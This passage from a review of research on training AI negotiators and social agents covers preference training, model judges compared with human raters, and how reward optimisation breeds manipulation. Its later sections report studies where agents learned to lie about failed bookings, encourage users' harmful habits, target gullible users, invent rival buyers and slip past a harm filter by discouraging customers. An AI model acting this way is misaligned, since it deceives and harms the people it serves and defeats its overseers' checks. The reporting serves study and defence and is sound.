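Losers made this way can teach a collector to avoid crude mistakes, especially automatic concessions. They also take little work to produce, because nobody has to replay a conversation or judge the result. They seem to have helped, since supervised training on the unassisted model's dialogues lowered the collector's combined index, while DPO with the same source of winners raised it. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

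But a model learns little from such pairs about choosing between two sensible repayment plans, because the rejected reply seldom contains one. As in DecoupledESC, the pairs also don't show how the other person would have responded to the rejected reply. Some rejected replies may be good ones, since deleting an instruction about discounts makes no difference on a turn about payment dates. The preferred replies come from a model about ten times larger, so the model trained with DPO may have partly learned the larger model's style.

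A better rejected response for this purpose would be a reasonable offer that the same collector made at the same point but that led to a worse plan. Finding such offers would require replays, as in SDPO, but the computed indices would make the replays easy to rank.

### Holding out and closing deals

Bergemann and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then trained them further with online reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced the number of deals. Reinforcement learning restored the number of deals, but the models lost part of the extra surplus.

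The researchers blame the reward, which didn't distinguish a sensible refusal from a deal that loses money. This matters because about 35% of their scenarios have no price that suits both sides. Their explanation is plausible, since a negotiator can be firm and still close deals. In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five larger models, OpenAI's o3 opened at three times its cost as a seller, then made larger concessions than any other seller. It captured 77.0% of the surplus and closed 95.6% of the possible deals, both the highest among sellers. Among buyers, Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest but captured the least surplus (24.3%) and closed the fewest deals.

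In the Craigslist experiments by Hua and colleagues, reinforcement learning made the agent firmer. They report each offer relative to the gap between the buyer's target and the asking price. The table converts their averages to dollars for an item listed at $275 with a buyer's target of $209.

| Buyer | First offer | Second | Third | Fourth | Opens below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | $212 | $232 | $236 | $239 | 3% |
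| Supervised training | $129 | $189 | $204 | $205 | 71% |
| Then reinforcement learning | $111 | $161 | $194 | $210 | 78% |

Most of the drop in the buyer's opening offer came from imitation, while reinforcement learning mainly slowed the buyer's next two concessions. In one pair of negotiations over the same item, the untrained buyer opened at $209 and paid the full $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, refused $250 and paid $190.

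Reinforcement learning alone failed here because the untrained model almost never opened with a low offer, so there was nothing to reward. This is a good reason to begin training with demonstrations. The reward stops rising once the price reaches the buyer's target, which may be why the fourth offer returns almost exactly to that target.

But imitation can also make a model concede too much. When the same base model learned to divide camping supplies, supervised training raised the share of games in which it did so from 17.3% to 29.4%. Reinforcement learning without that supervised stage lowered the share from 17.3% to 13.6%. These effects probably depend on how the demonstrators bargain in supervised training and on the reward assigned to failure in reinforcement learning.

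In the scheduling task, failing to arrange a meeting scores 0, the same as accepting the agent's worst available time, so the agent loses nothing by refusing that time. After training, it arranged meetings in 74% of cases and got its best time in 38%. A model trained only on buying goods arranged 92% but got its best time in 16%. Tabacof and Joglekar instead penalize failure by 0.3, which makes even the worst contract score higher than no deal, so their sellers can't learn when to walk away.

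Skills carried over mostly between similar tasks. Training on Craigslist raised the score on a second buying task from 0.174 to 0.491, but training on scheduling lowered the Craigslist score from 0.318 to 0.167. Hua and colleagues also tried to teach the model to reason about its opponent. Simply asking it to infer the other side's preferences and predict its next move lowered the average score on four tasks from 0.454 to 0.353. Supervised training on GPT-5.2's negotiations raised the average to 0.500, and adding GPT-5.2's inferences and predictions to the training data raised it to 0.546. Models that predicted the next move better tended to negotiate better, while skill at inferring preferences made little difference.

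### Sellers trained on a formula alone

Tabacof and Joglekar trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers, using the same computed reward, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers. Each seller then took part in 1,152 negotiations with two buyers it had not faced in training, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The scores below are the outcome part of the reward, which ranges from −0.3 to 1.

| Parameters | Untrained | Gain at the standard learning rate | Gain at three times that rate |
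|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 billion | 0.423 | +0.001 | +0.037 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.429 | +0.023 | +0.089 |
| 12 billion | 0.525 | +0.063 | +0.076 |
| 31 billion | 0.542 | +0.078 | +0.080 |

At the standard rate, small models seem unable to learn to sell, but tripling the rate removes much of that pattern, even though those runs were about half as long. The researchers trained each version only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture, so the exact relation between size and gain is unclear. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.515 as a seller and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.504, both slightly below the untrained 12-billion-parameter model.

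Sellers trained on the same reward gained in different ways. For the two larger sellers at the standard rate, the buyer's loss equalled about 90% of the seller's gain, so training mostly moved value from buyer to seller. At the tripled rate, the buyer's loss equalled about half of the seller's gain, and the two sides' combined total rose. Nothing in the reward favors the second outcome, so trainers who want it should measure the buyer's result and, ideally, include it in the reward.

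The 2.3-billion-parameter seller trained at ten times the standard rate, which probably exploited the loophole, gained 0.050 on average. But it scored 0.175 higher with GPT-5.6-Terra, a model related to its training buyers, than with Claude Sonnet 5. For the other sellers of that size, the difference was between 0.032 and 0.079. Testing only with GPT buyers would have made this seller look much better than it was.

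### Scoring the outcome, the dialogue or each turn

The final terms of a negotiation don't show which reply led to them. A judge that scores every turn can suggest which one did, but then the reward depends on the judge's opinion again. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these signals in offline training on a fixed set of 8,000 simulated negotiations. Its main task is also debt collection, with a creditor who wants repayment sooner.

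The system uses a selector to pick one of 28 emotions for each reply and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write the reply in that tone. The Qwen model first goes through supervised training on selected examples. A final stage then raises the probability of replies that scored above average and lowers that of the rest, while limiting how far the model moves from the supervised version. Unlike DPO, this stage scores replies individually, so it does not need pairs of replies.

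The researchers tried three signals.

- The outcome signal adds up how much more the other side conceded than the agent did, with less credit for later turns. It then adds 2 for a deal or subtracts 2 for none.
- The whole-dialogue signal is a judge's single score for the conversation, copied to every turn.
- The per-turn signal is a judge's separate score for each reply.

The table gives utility, the percentage of the possible gain that the agent secured, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

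| Stage | Outcome | Whole-dialogue judge | Per-turn judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing emotions | 63.6 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Choosing examples to imitate | 69.8 (with per-turn scores) | 49.6 | 61.6 |
| Final stage | 54.5 | 69.7 | 72.2 |

The results are too noisy to support Long and colleagues' conclusion that each stage needs a different signal. There were only 20 test scenarios, and each average has a standard error of roughly 8 points, so the per-turn judge's lead over the whole-dialogue judge in the final stage is weak evidence of a real difference. The outcome signal's low score in that stage is more suggestive, and it makes sense because copying one result to every turn rewards the bad replies in a successful negotiation along with the good ones.

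The per-turn scores may also be unreliable. When DeepSeek-V3 rescored the examples for the final stage, it agreed with the original judge's ordering only 59.3% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The agent trained on the new scores reached a utility of 63.5, compared with 72.2 for the agent trained on the original scores. With so little agreement between judges, a per-turn score isn't necessarily more informative than the negotiation's result.

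The study also uses DPO-trained negotiators as baselines. On 100 further scenarios, EmoDistill beat two DPO versions by 18.2 and 12.1 points. These versions used $\beta$ values of 0.01 and 0.001, far below the 0.1 in SDPO, so better-tuned DPO might have come closer. EmoDistill's lead over ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training, was 6.9 points in one setting, which could be chance. The comparison gives reason not to assume that DPO suits bargaining, but it doesn't establish that per-turn scores beat preference pairs.

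How strongly training pushes the model away from poor replies may matter as much as the source of the scores. Utility was 73.2 when the final stage ignored below-average replies, 82.5 when it gave them half weight and 72.2 when it gave them full weight. These results come from the same 20 scenarios, so the best setting is uncertain, but half weight is easy to try.

### Recognising a bad negotiator

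An agent can achieve an excellent deal rate by accepting any deal. In one item-splitting game, hats and balls were worth 5 points each to Hua and colleagues' untrained model and books were worth nothing, yet after some resistance it accepted a single book. The warning sign in a transcript is a large concession right after a refusal, with nothing received in return. The agent may also reveal its limit. The untrained Craigslist buyer mentioned its private target in 52.7% of its messages, which fell to 1.0% after supervised training.

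This failure shows up in the agent's average share of the surplus and in scenarios where no price suits both sides, so any deal is a mistake. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4.1 looked competent as a seller, but it agreed to sell at a loss in 11.5% of such scenarios when o3 was the buyer.

An agent that never concedes shows the opposite pattern, closing few deals but on good terms. A version of EmoDistill without the emotion selector secured 76.7% of the possible gain when it reached a deal, but it failed half the time, so its overall utility was 38.4. Averages over completed deals leave out these failures. The concession rate measures the behavior more directly, as the fraction of the gap between its current offer and its limit that an agent gives up in each round. A buyer with a limit of $300 who moves from $200 to $220 has conceded 20%. A rate near zero in failed negotiations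 means that the agent kept replying but hardly changed its offer, as Tabacof and Joglekar's seller did after training at ten times the standard learning rate.

Scores can miss repeated demands that are easy to spot in a transcript. Hua and colleagues' untrained model sometimes proposed almost the same split until its partner left. With a more patient partner, the repetition might only have increased the number of rounds. Trainers can also count repeated wording. The seller trained at ten times the standard rate began 53.4% of its turns with "I appreciate". At three times the standard rate, the largest seller began 30.3% of its turns with one repeated phrase, although it had passed all four of the researchers' planned checks, which included deal rate and formatting.

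Bluffing is harder to detect because it tends to raise the score. Supervised training increased the Craigslist buyer's references to market prices from 3.7% of messages to 29.6%. The buyer had no market data, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that it made up some of these references. Reinforcement learning then made the buyer mention firm limits and final offers more often. The reward doesn't penalize either habit, just as simulated success didn't penalize the planners that learned to threaten a compliant seller. Trainers can measure bluffing by checking each factual claim against the information the agent was given, and each "final offer" against the offer that came next.

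## Checking the model judge against people

Most of the results so far are scores from a model judge. Researchers usually justify the judge by its agreement with human ratings, but they mostly measured that agreement on agents that had never trained on the judge's scores. An agent that trains on them learns whatever the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong, so its scores can rise without an improvement that people would recognise.

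### GPT-4 and human ratings in SOTOPIA

Zhou and colleagues sampled 200 SOTOPIA conversations in which people or prompted models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and MPT) played the characters. Several online workers rated each conversation without being told whether a person or a model played each character, and GPT-4 answered the same questions. The table gives the correlation between GPT-4's score and the average human score.

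| Dimension | Model characters | Human characters |
|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Secret | 0.22 | – |

Even for goal completion, GPT-4's scores account for only about half of the variation in human scores, since 0.71 squared is 0.50. Some of the rest comes from the workers, who agreed with one another only moderately. When GPT-4 differed from people, it was more likely to score higher, especially on social rules and secrets.

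### After training on GPT-4's scores

*SOTOPIA-π* used GPT-4's goal scores to filter the conversations for supervised training. The second round kept only the top-scoring fifth of Mistral-7B's own conversations. To test the result, the researchers had each agent hold 28 conversations with GPT-3.5, two in each of 14 hard scenarios. Two people rated each conversation without knowing which character the tested agent had played. The scores are for goal completion, and the last column shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and people's.

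| Agent | GPT-4's score | People's score | Gap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Trained on its own best conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Cloned from GPT-4 | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| Cloned, then trained on its own best | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 4.21 | 4.08 | 0.13 | – |
| GPT-4, prompted | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

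With GPT-4 as the judge, the best trained agent scored almost as high as the GPT-4 agent, but people rated it 0.96 points lower. The results differ because GPT-4 rated the trained agent 1.42 points higher than people did, and the GPT-4 agent only 0.64 points higher. The trained agent's lead over GPT-3.5 was also smaller in people's ratings, at 0.21 points compared with 1.50 in GPT-4's.

The training still worked to some extent. Between the untrained model and the best agent, the score given by GPT-4 rose by 2.46 and the score given by people rose by 1.40, a little over half as much.

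These figures are rough because 28 conversations is a small sample. The 0.96-point difference in human ratings wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.21), and the drop in correlation from 0.76 to 0.58 could also be chance. On a larger set of 140 hard conversations, GPT-4 as judge rated the best agent 0.58 points below the GPT-4 agent, so the near-tie in the smaller set was partly luck.

Most of the growth in the gap also came from cloning rather than the stricter selection that followed. The gap grew by 0.91 after Mistral copied GPT-4's conversations, which were filtered fairly loosely. Training on the top fifth of its own conversations widened the gap by only 0.28 when Mistral started untrained and by 0.15 when it had already copied GPT-4. This may be because a small model learns GPT-4's manner more easily than its skill, and GPT-4 as a judge gives higher scores for that manner.

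GPT-4 was also more lenient than people about social rules. It gave a perfect score to every conversation by two agents, one trained only to imitate GPT-4 and one trained only on its own conversations. People deducted an average of 0.61 and 0.89 points, respectively. An agent that a model judge scores well on social rules, as happened with SDPO in its retest, may therefore still commit violations that people would notice.

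### Why selection weakens a judge

Suppose the judge's score $J$ is the human rating $H$ plus an error $E$ that is unrelated to $H$. If both roughly follow a bell curve, the expected human difference between a winner and a loser is

$$
\mathbb{E}[H_w-H_l \mid J_w-J_l] = r^2\,(J_w-J_l), \qquad r^2=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(H)}{\operatorname{Var}(H)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}
$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the judge and people. With $r = 0.71$, a winner that the judge scores 4 points higher is only about 2 points better in people's eyes.

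If the errors were random, they would mostly waste training data, because an agent can't learn to reproduce noise. Errors that follow a pattern are more harmful. Suppose the judge adds a point whenever the agent ends with a warm summary of what both sides agreed, and people don't. If 10% of an untrained agent's conversations end this way, the judge overrates the agent by 0.1 points on average, which hardly affects the judge's agreement with people. If training raises the share to 90%, the same judge overrates the agent by 0.9 points.

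Preference pairs labelled by a judge create the same pressure, because DPO reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred reply from the rejected one, including the warm summary. Unlike filtered supervised training, DPO also makes replies without the summary less likely. Online methods such as Sotopia-RL apply the reward again at every update. *SOTOPIA-π* can't show how large the effect would be for DPO or for online methods.

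The 0.71 may also overstate how reliably the judge chooses winners. It comes from conversations in different scenarios between agents of very different ability. SDPO picks each winner from five replays by one agent in one scenario. Those replays probably differ less in quality, so the judge's errors matter more. SDPO also starts from an agent trained to imitate GPT-4-turbo, a close relative of its judge, so it combines selection with imitation.

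### Three judges, one ranking

Later evidence is more favorable to model judges. In *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained social agents to decide how much to think before each reply, using AMPO, a form of online reinforcement learning based on GRPO. To make it harder for the agent to exploit the final judge, they used Qwen2.5-72B to score replies during training and GPT-4o for the main test. They also added two more judges. The table gives goal scores for all SOTOPIA tasks and for the hard ones.

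| Judge | GRPO, all / hard | AMPO, all / hard | AMPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.87 / 7.44 | 8.95 / 7.85 | 0.08 / 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.55 / 7.00 | 8.64 / 7.31 | 0.09 / 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8.97 / 8.44 | 9.08 / 8.58 | 0.11 / 0.14 |

AMPO scored higher with every judge, so its lead doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked the other two judges against people in SOTOPIA. Both agents also trained on the same judge's scores. If that training inflated both agents' scores by a point, their ranking would stay the same and none of the judges' scores would reveal the inflation.

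Adding judges helps less when they make similar mistakes. If each judge's error has variance $v$ and the errors of any two judges have correlation $c$, the error in the average of $k$ judges has variance

$$
v\left(c+\frac{1-c}{k}\right)
$$

With $c = 0.6$, three judges remove 27% of the variance, ten remove 36%, and no number can remove more than 40%. Adding judges doesn't reduce a bias they all share, such as one toward long and polite replies. However many judges there are, they also can't detect a false claim if none of them has access to the facts.

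AMPO's other tests are better evidence of whether the training helped at all. In a buying and selling game that the agents hadn't trained on, with GPT-4o as the partner, average profit rose from 11.90 for the untrained Qwen model to 16.75 with GRPO and 17.94 with AMPO. These figures don't depend on a judge's opinion, so they show a real gain in bargaining, but they don't show whether the agents bargained honestly.

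Three annotators also compared AMPO's conversations with those of GRPO and two supervised methods. They preferred AMPO on goals, relationships and material benefits, and the researchers report no sign that it had exploited its reward. This supports AMPO's lead, but the comparison could miss a fault that all four trained agents share.

Testing with a different judge, GPT-4o, suggests that the training judge rewarded extra length that didn't raise GPT-4o's scores. Early in the project, the agent wrote longer answers without better strategy, so the researchers added a length penalty. When they removed it, AMPO's output grew from 647 to 1,617 tokens per turn, including its reasoning, while the goal score GPT-4o gave it fell from 8.95 to 8.64.

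### When the judge can see who won

In *SOTOPIA*, nobody can say for certain who did best. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) avoids this problem by using 22 games, including bargaining, bluffing and Werewolf, whose rules decide the outcome. Ten models played them 4,588 times, and Qwen3.8-27B scored every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions.

In 15,501 comparisons between players in the same game, the player with the better result had the higher overall score 92.5% of the time, counting ties as half. When the goal score was left out of the overall score, agreement was 81.0%. Ranking the ten models by average score gave almost exactly the same order as ranking them by wins and losses.

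This is weak evidence of how well the judge assesses social skill, because the transcript shows who won. The result can also influence the other six scores, so even the 81.0% may partly reflect it. A harder test would be to end the transcript before the result is clear and have the judge predict the winner.

High agreement isn't evidence of good conduct either. Deception within the rules didn't count as a violation, and the social-rules score was zero, the best possible, almost everywhere. In a game about hiding one's identity, a judge that agrees with the result will often reward successful lying. That suits the game, but anyone using the same scores to train a sales agent would need a different rule about deception.

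The results on secrets are more encouraging, because GPT-4 originally agreed with people least on this measure. Models that the judge scored better on secrecy also tended to do better on FANToM, a test of reasoning about what others know, and PrivacyLens, a test of privacy norms. Direct counts of leaked secrets in two of the games followed a similar pattern. A judge can probably recognise a secret when a player states it outright.

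None of the ten models had trained on this judge's scores, so the study doesn't show what happens after such training. He et al. also caution that their results don't establish how the models would perform with people.

### Repetition that the goal score ignores

A judge can also give an accurate goal score but overlook faults that would bother a person. *SOTOPIA-Ω* reports that agents often repeated themselves or drifted off topic, yet GPT-4's goal scores didn't fall when they did. To measure repetition, the researchers compared the meaning of an agent's turns within a conversation. Their diversity score is, in essence,

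$$
S_{\text{div}} = \big(\,\overline{1-s^{10}}\,\big)^{10}
$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two turns and the bar denotes an average over pairs. The inner power makes the score sensitive only to near-repeats. A similarity of 0.7 becomes 0.03, while 0.99 becomes 0.90.

The project trained its own agents by supervised learning on conversations in which Qwen2.5-72B followed negotiation strategies. The table shows results for agents talking to copies of themselves, with diversity as a percentage.

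| Agent | Goal | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.60 | 91.5 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 4.27 | 17.3 |
| Mistral-7B, best *SOTOPIA-π* agent | 8.25 | 77.4 |
| Mistral-7B, trained with *SOTOPIA-Ω* | 8.73 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 8.45 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with *SOTOPIA-Ω* | 8.91 | 81.9 |

Both agents trained with *SOTOPIA-Ω* beat GPT-4 on goals but repeated themselves more than GPT-4 did. Training didn't cause the repetition, since both agents' diversity rose, but the goal score doesn't reflect the remaining difference. Nobody asked people how much the repetition bothered them. The relevance measure is less independent than the diversity measure because it comes from GPT-4's own ratings of each turn.

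### Testing a trained agent

These studies suggest a procedure for checking whether a higher score reflects a better agent. Trainers should apply it to the untrained and supervised models as well as the final one, because they need the earlier models for comparison to see whether the gap between the judge's ratings and people's has grown.

1. Score the conversations with judges from model families that took no part in training. If the gain disappears, the agent has learned one judge's taste. If it remains, the judges may still share a bias.
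2. Repeat the test with partners from unseen families. This can reveal tactics that work only on the training partner. It should be a separate step, because changing judge and partner together makes it hard to tell which one caused a drop.
3. Have people rate a random sample of conversations without knowing which agent produced them. This is the direct test for judge-pleasing. Judging by the spread of ratings in *SOTOPIA-π*, detecting a 1-point difference reliably would take about 60 scenarios with two conversations each, and a half-point difference would take about 240.
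4. Compare agents at equal length by limiting the words in each reply. Cutting finished transcripts is a poorer method, because it can remove the agreement at the end. If the limit removes the gain, the agent was relying on saying more. That may still be useful to the listener, so it isn't proof of judge-pleasing.
5. Rate the conversation from the other party's side. This can reveal an agent that wins at its partner's expense, or one that gives too much away.
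6. Check factual claims against a record of what was true in the scenario and what the agent knew. This can catch lies that every judge and rater believed, such as an invented rival buyer, provided the trainers recorded beforehand whether a rival existed.

The fifth step affects how to read the *SOTOPIA-π* results. People gave GPT-3.5 a goal score of 2.98 when it talked to the untrained model, 3.64 when it talked to the GPT-4 agent, and 5.55 when it talked to the best trained agent, which itself scored 4.29. The researchers take the rise as a sign that both sides were achieving their goals, and the two sides' combined score was higher than with the GPT-4 agent. But the trained agent may also have been too easy to persuade, like the cloned agent in the SDPO experiments. If so, GPT-4, as the judge, may have overrated the agent because its conversations ended in friendly agreement.

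Such ratings are still an observer's opinion of a simulated partner. A person who took part could also report whether they felt pressured and, in a later survey, whether they still endorse what they agreed to.

The human raters in *SOTOPIA-π* did not discuss their scores with anyone, but the researchers discarded about 20% of the data and collected new ratings, mostly because two raters disagreed strongly. This makes the averages less noisy. In a test for manipulation, it would be better to keep these cases and read them, since one rater may have noticed a trick that the other missed.

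## How training can produce manipulation

Agents can learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. When a dialogue that contains a lie or a threat scores higher than an honest one, it becomes the preferred example in a pair. Training then makes everything in that dialogue more likely, including the lie or threat, and the trainers may never have read the dialogue.

Repeated training makes this worse. Suppose a seller invents a rival buyer in 5% of its conversations. It gets a good price in 60% of those, but in only 30% of its honest conversations, so 9.5% of its successes contain the lie. If the seller learns to imitate its successes exactly, and the trainers repeat the process with new conversations, it will lie 17% of the time after two rounds and 63% after five.

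A manipulative dialogue can score higher for several reasons.

- The goal rewards it. A threat that gets a lower price counts as a success if only the price matters, even when the other side notices and resents it. Dialogue planners increasingly used threats and shaming in simulation for this reason.
- The partner can't detect it. The invented rival buyer is an example. Training for political persuasion similarly made some models less accurate without costing them persuasiveness.
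- The feedback comes from the person being influenced. If customers rate an agent, it can earn a good rating by solving their problem or by making them believe it has. Knowing the facts doesn't always help, because someone who wants to hear that one more cigarette is fine may rate that answer highly.

### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is rewarded for user approval. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

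DPO doesn't suit such ratings, because a thumbs-up for one reply doesn't show what the user would have thought of another. The researchers instead used Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, which needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based the method on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Its loss is

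$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad
v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\log\rho(y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \log\rho(y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad} \end{cases}
$$

- $\rho(y)$ and $\sigma$ have the same meaning as in DPO. $\beta$ again affects how far the policy strays from the reference model.
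- $z_0$ is the reference point. It measures how far the policy's replies in general have moved from the reference model, and it is never below 0.
- $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights on good and bad replies, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever of the two applies.

With $\beta = 0.1$ and both weights at 1, the loss starts at 0.5. If training raises a good reply's log-ratio to 2 while $z_0$ reaches only 0.5, the loss falls to 0.46. If $z_0$ also reaches 2, the loss returns to 0.5. Drifting away from the reference model in general therefore does little to lower the loss, so the policy has to learn what makes a reply good.

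Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, even when they made KTO's training examples by splitting up preference pairs. They tested ordinary chatbot answers, not goal-driven dialogue.

Williams and colleagues repeated four steps until the average rating stopped rising.

1. The current model talks to simulated users, each in a different situation written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
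2. Another model, usually an untrained copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, plays the user and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest are dropped.
4. The model trains on the labelled replies with KTO.

They did this separately in four settings.

| Setting | Turns | The user's situation | What the agent learned |
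|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | 2 | Wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To say the booking succeeded, discourage it or ignore the error |
| Action advice | 2 | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | 1 | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

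Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considers taking medication from work to sell. The trained model calls this a temporary loan and praises the pharmacist for being proactive.

The booking agent had few honest ways to please its customers. Its booking tool always failed, and the error message included an instruction not to suggest making the booking. The agent could admit the failure, but it could not offer to try again, as a good human agent normally would to keep a customer happy.

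Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful. Early experiments with supervised training on the highest-rated conversations gave similar results to KTO, but more slowly and less reliably.

### Finding the susceptible users

Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if an agent can win their approval by harmful means. They varied the share of gameable users in therapy conversations, and even when it was only 2%, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because notes from earlier conversations described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

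In further experiments, half of the users were gameable and the clues identifying them were less obvious. When the only difference in the notes was a favorite color, red for gameable users and blue for the rest, the model learned to target gameable users even faster. When the notes and opening messages didn't differ at all, the model had to identify gameable users during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

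That last result is the most relevant to dialogue training, because a negotiator or salesperson can ask questions and adapt to the answers. The result also shows that an agent may harm people it has misjudged. But the researchers didn't test whether the agent could identify a 2% minority through conversation alone, which would be much harder.

Targeting makes the problem hard to notice. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity. Written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When the researchers told a model trained with 10% gameable users to reason before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

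### Safety data and filtering

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples from two safety datasets into the training data. This reduced harmful behavior only slightly, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. In therapy talk, the added examples improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests without making its behavior less harmful, so developers who relied on those tests could wrongly conclude that the model had become safer.

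GPT-4o-mini then removed conversations in which the agent behaved harmfully. One version of this filter used a general instruction, another a list of principles, and a third a five-point harm scale. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

In booking assistance, filtering stopped the agent from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the agent learned to talk customers out of booking instead, for example by questioning a trip because of the weather. The researchers had even told the judge that customers couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding an error was deceptive. The judge could detect a false confirmation, but it seems to have classified the discouragement as ordinary advice.

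In therapy talk and political questions, the judge did remove most of the clearly harmful conversations, but training on the rest still made the model harmful. This is likely because the highest-rated conversations that passed were the ones closest to being removed, so each round still pushed the model toward harmful behavior.

### Is the simulated feedback realistic enough?

Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their setup are unrealistic. They say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge, not to estimate how often it would. They also argue that a small minority of gameable users is enough. They expect such a minority to exist because people like to have their views confirmed, rate replies before the consequences are clear, and can't see everything a chatbot does. Some may also reward harmful replies on purpose. They didn't train on real users' feedback because of cost and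 ethical problems, but they cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators.

This defense is convincing for bookings. Almost anyone who can't see the error will be pleased to hear that the booking went through, so the lie doesn't require an unusually gullible customer. But customers would eventually discover the truth, and a company that waited for complaints before labelling its data would get different labels.

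The defense is weaker for action advice. In that setting, the researchers designed simulated users to enjoy the harmful action after taking it, which could lead them to rate the agent more highly. The 2% result also relies on notes that reveal which users are gameable, and on those users rewarding harmful replies more consistently than real users would.

The rise in the average rating isn't surprising, because the researchers decided what would earn approval. It is more informative that training so easily undid the model's earlier safety training. The model sampled replies at random, with no special method for discovering harmful tactics, and training reinforced the small differences that users preferred. That seems a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it isn't an estimate of how common the problem would be among real users.

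### Moloch's Bargain

An audience can also reward false claims because it can't check them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played these people, using different biographies, and saw the messages but not the facts behind them.

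El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning is supervised training on the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains the model to predict each audience member's comments on the two messages. Unlike DPO, neither method uses the losing message as a negative example.

The paper's headline results pair a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation. However, the two figures in each pair come from different training runs. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, and the deceptive marketing figure comes from Llama with text feedback. The vote figure comes from Llama with text feedback, and the disinformation figure comes from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning.

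The table lists each gain beside the share of the same model's messages, before and after training, that GPT-4o flagged for false claims. A gain is the number of percentage points by which the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%.

| Model and method | Sales gain | Misleading pitches | Vote gain | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | 2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% |
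| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | 3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | 4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | 4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% |

The 6.3% therefore means simulated customers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, not that it sold 6.3% more products. The 14.0% is a relative increase in misleading pitches from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. Even this small rise is doubtful, because in two of GPT-4o's three checks, it flagged 2.54% of pitches both before and after training.

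The evidence on elections is somewhat stronger, since disinformation rose in all four comparisons. But each rise was only 13 to 16 more flagged statements out of 1,024, so any one of them could be due to chance. El and Zou then repeated the experiment with an audience described by traits such as age and income instead of biographies. The trained models gained slightly more votes than in the first experiment. The change in disinformation averaged zero, ranging from a 12.0% fall to a 7.9% rise, so a model can apparently learn to win votes without making more false claims.

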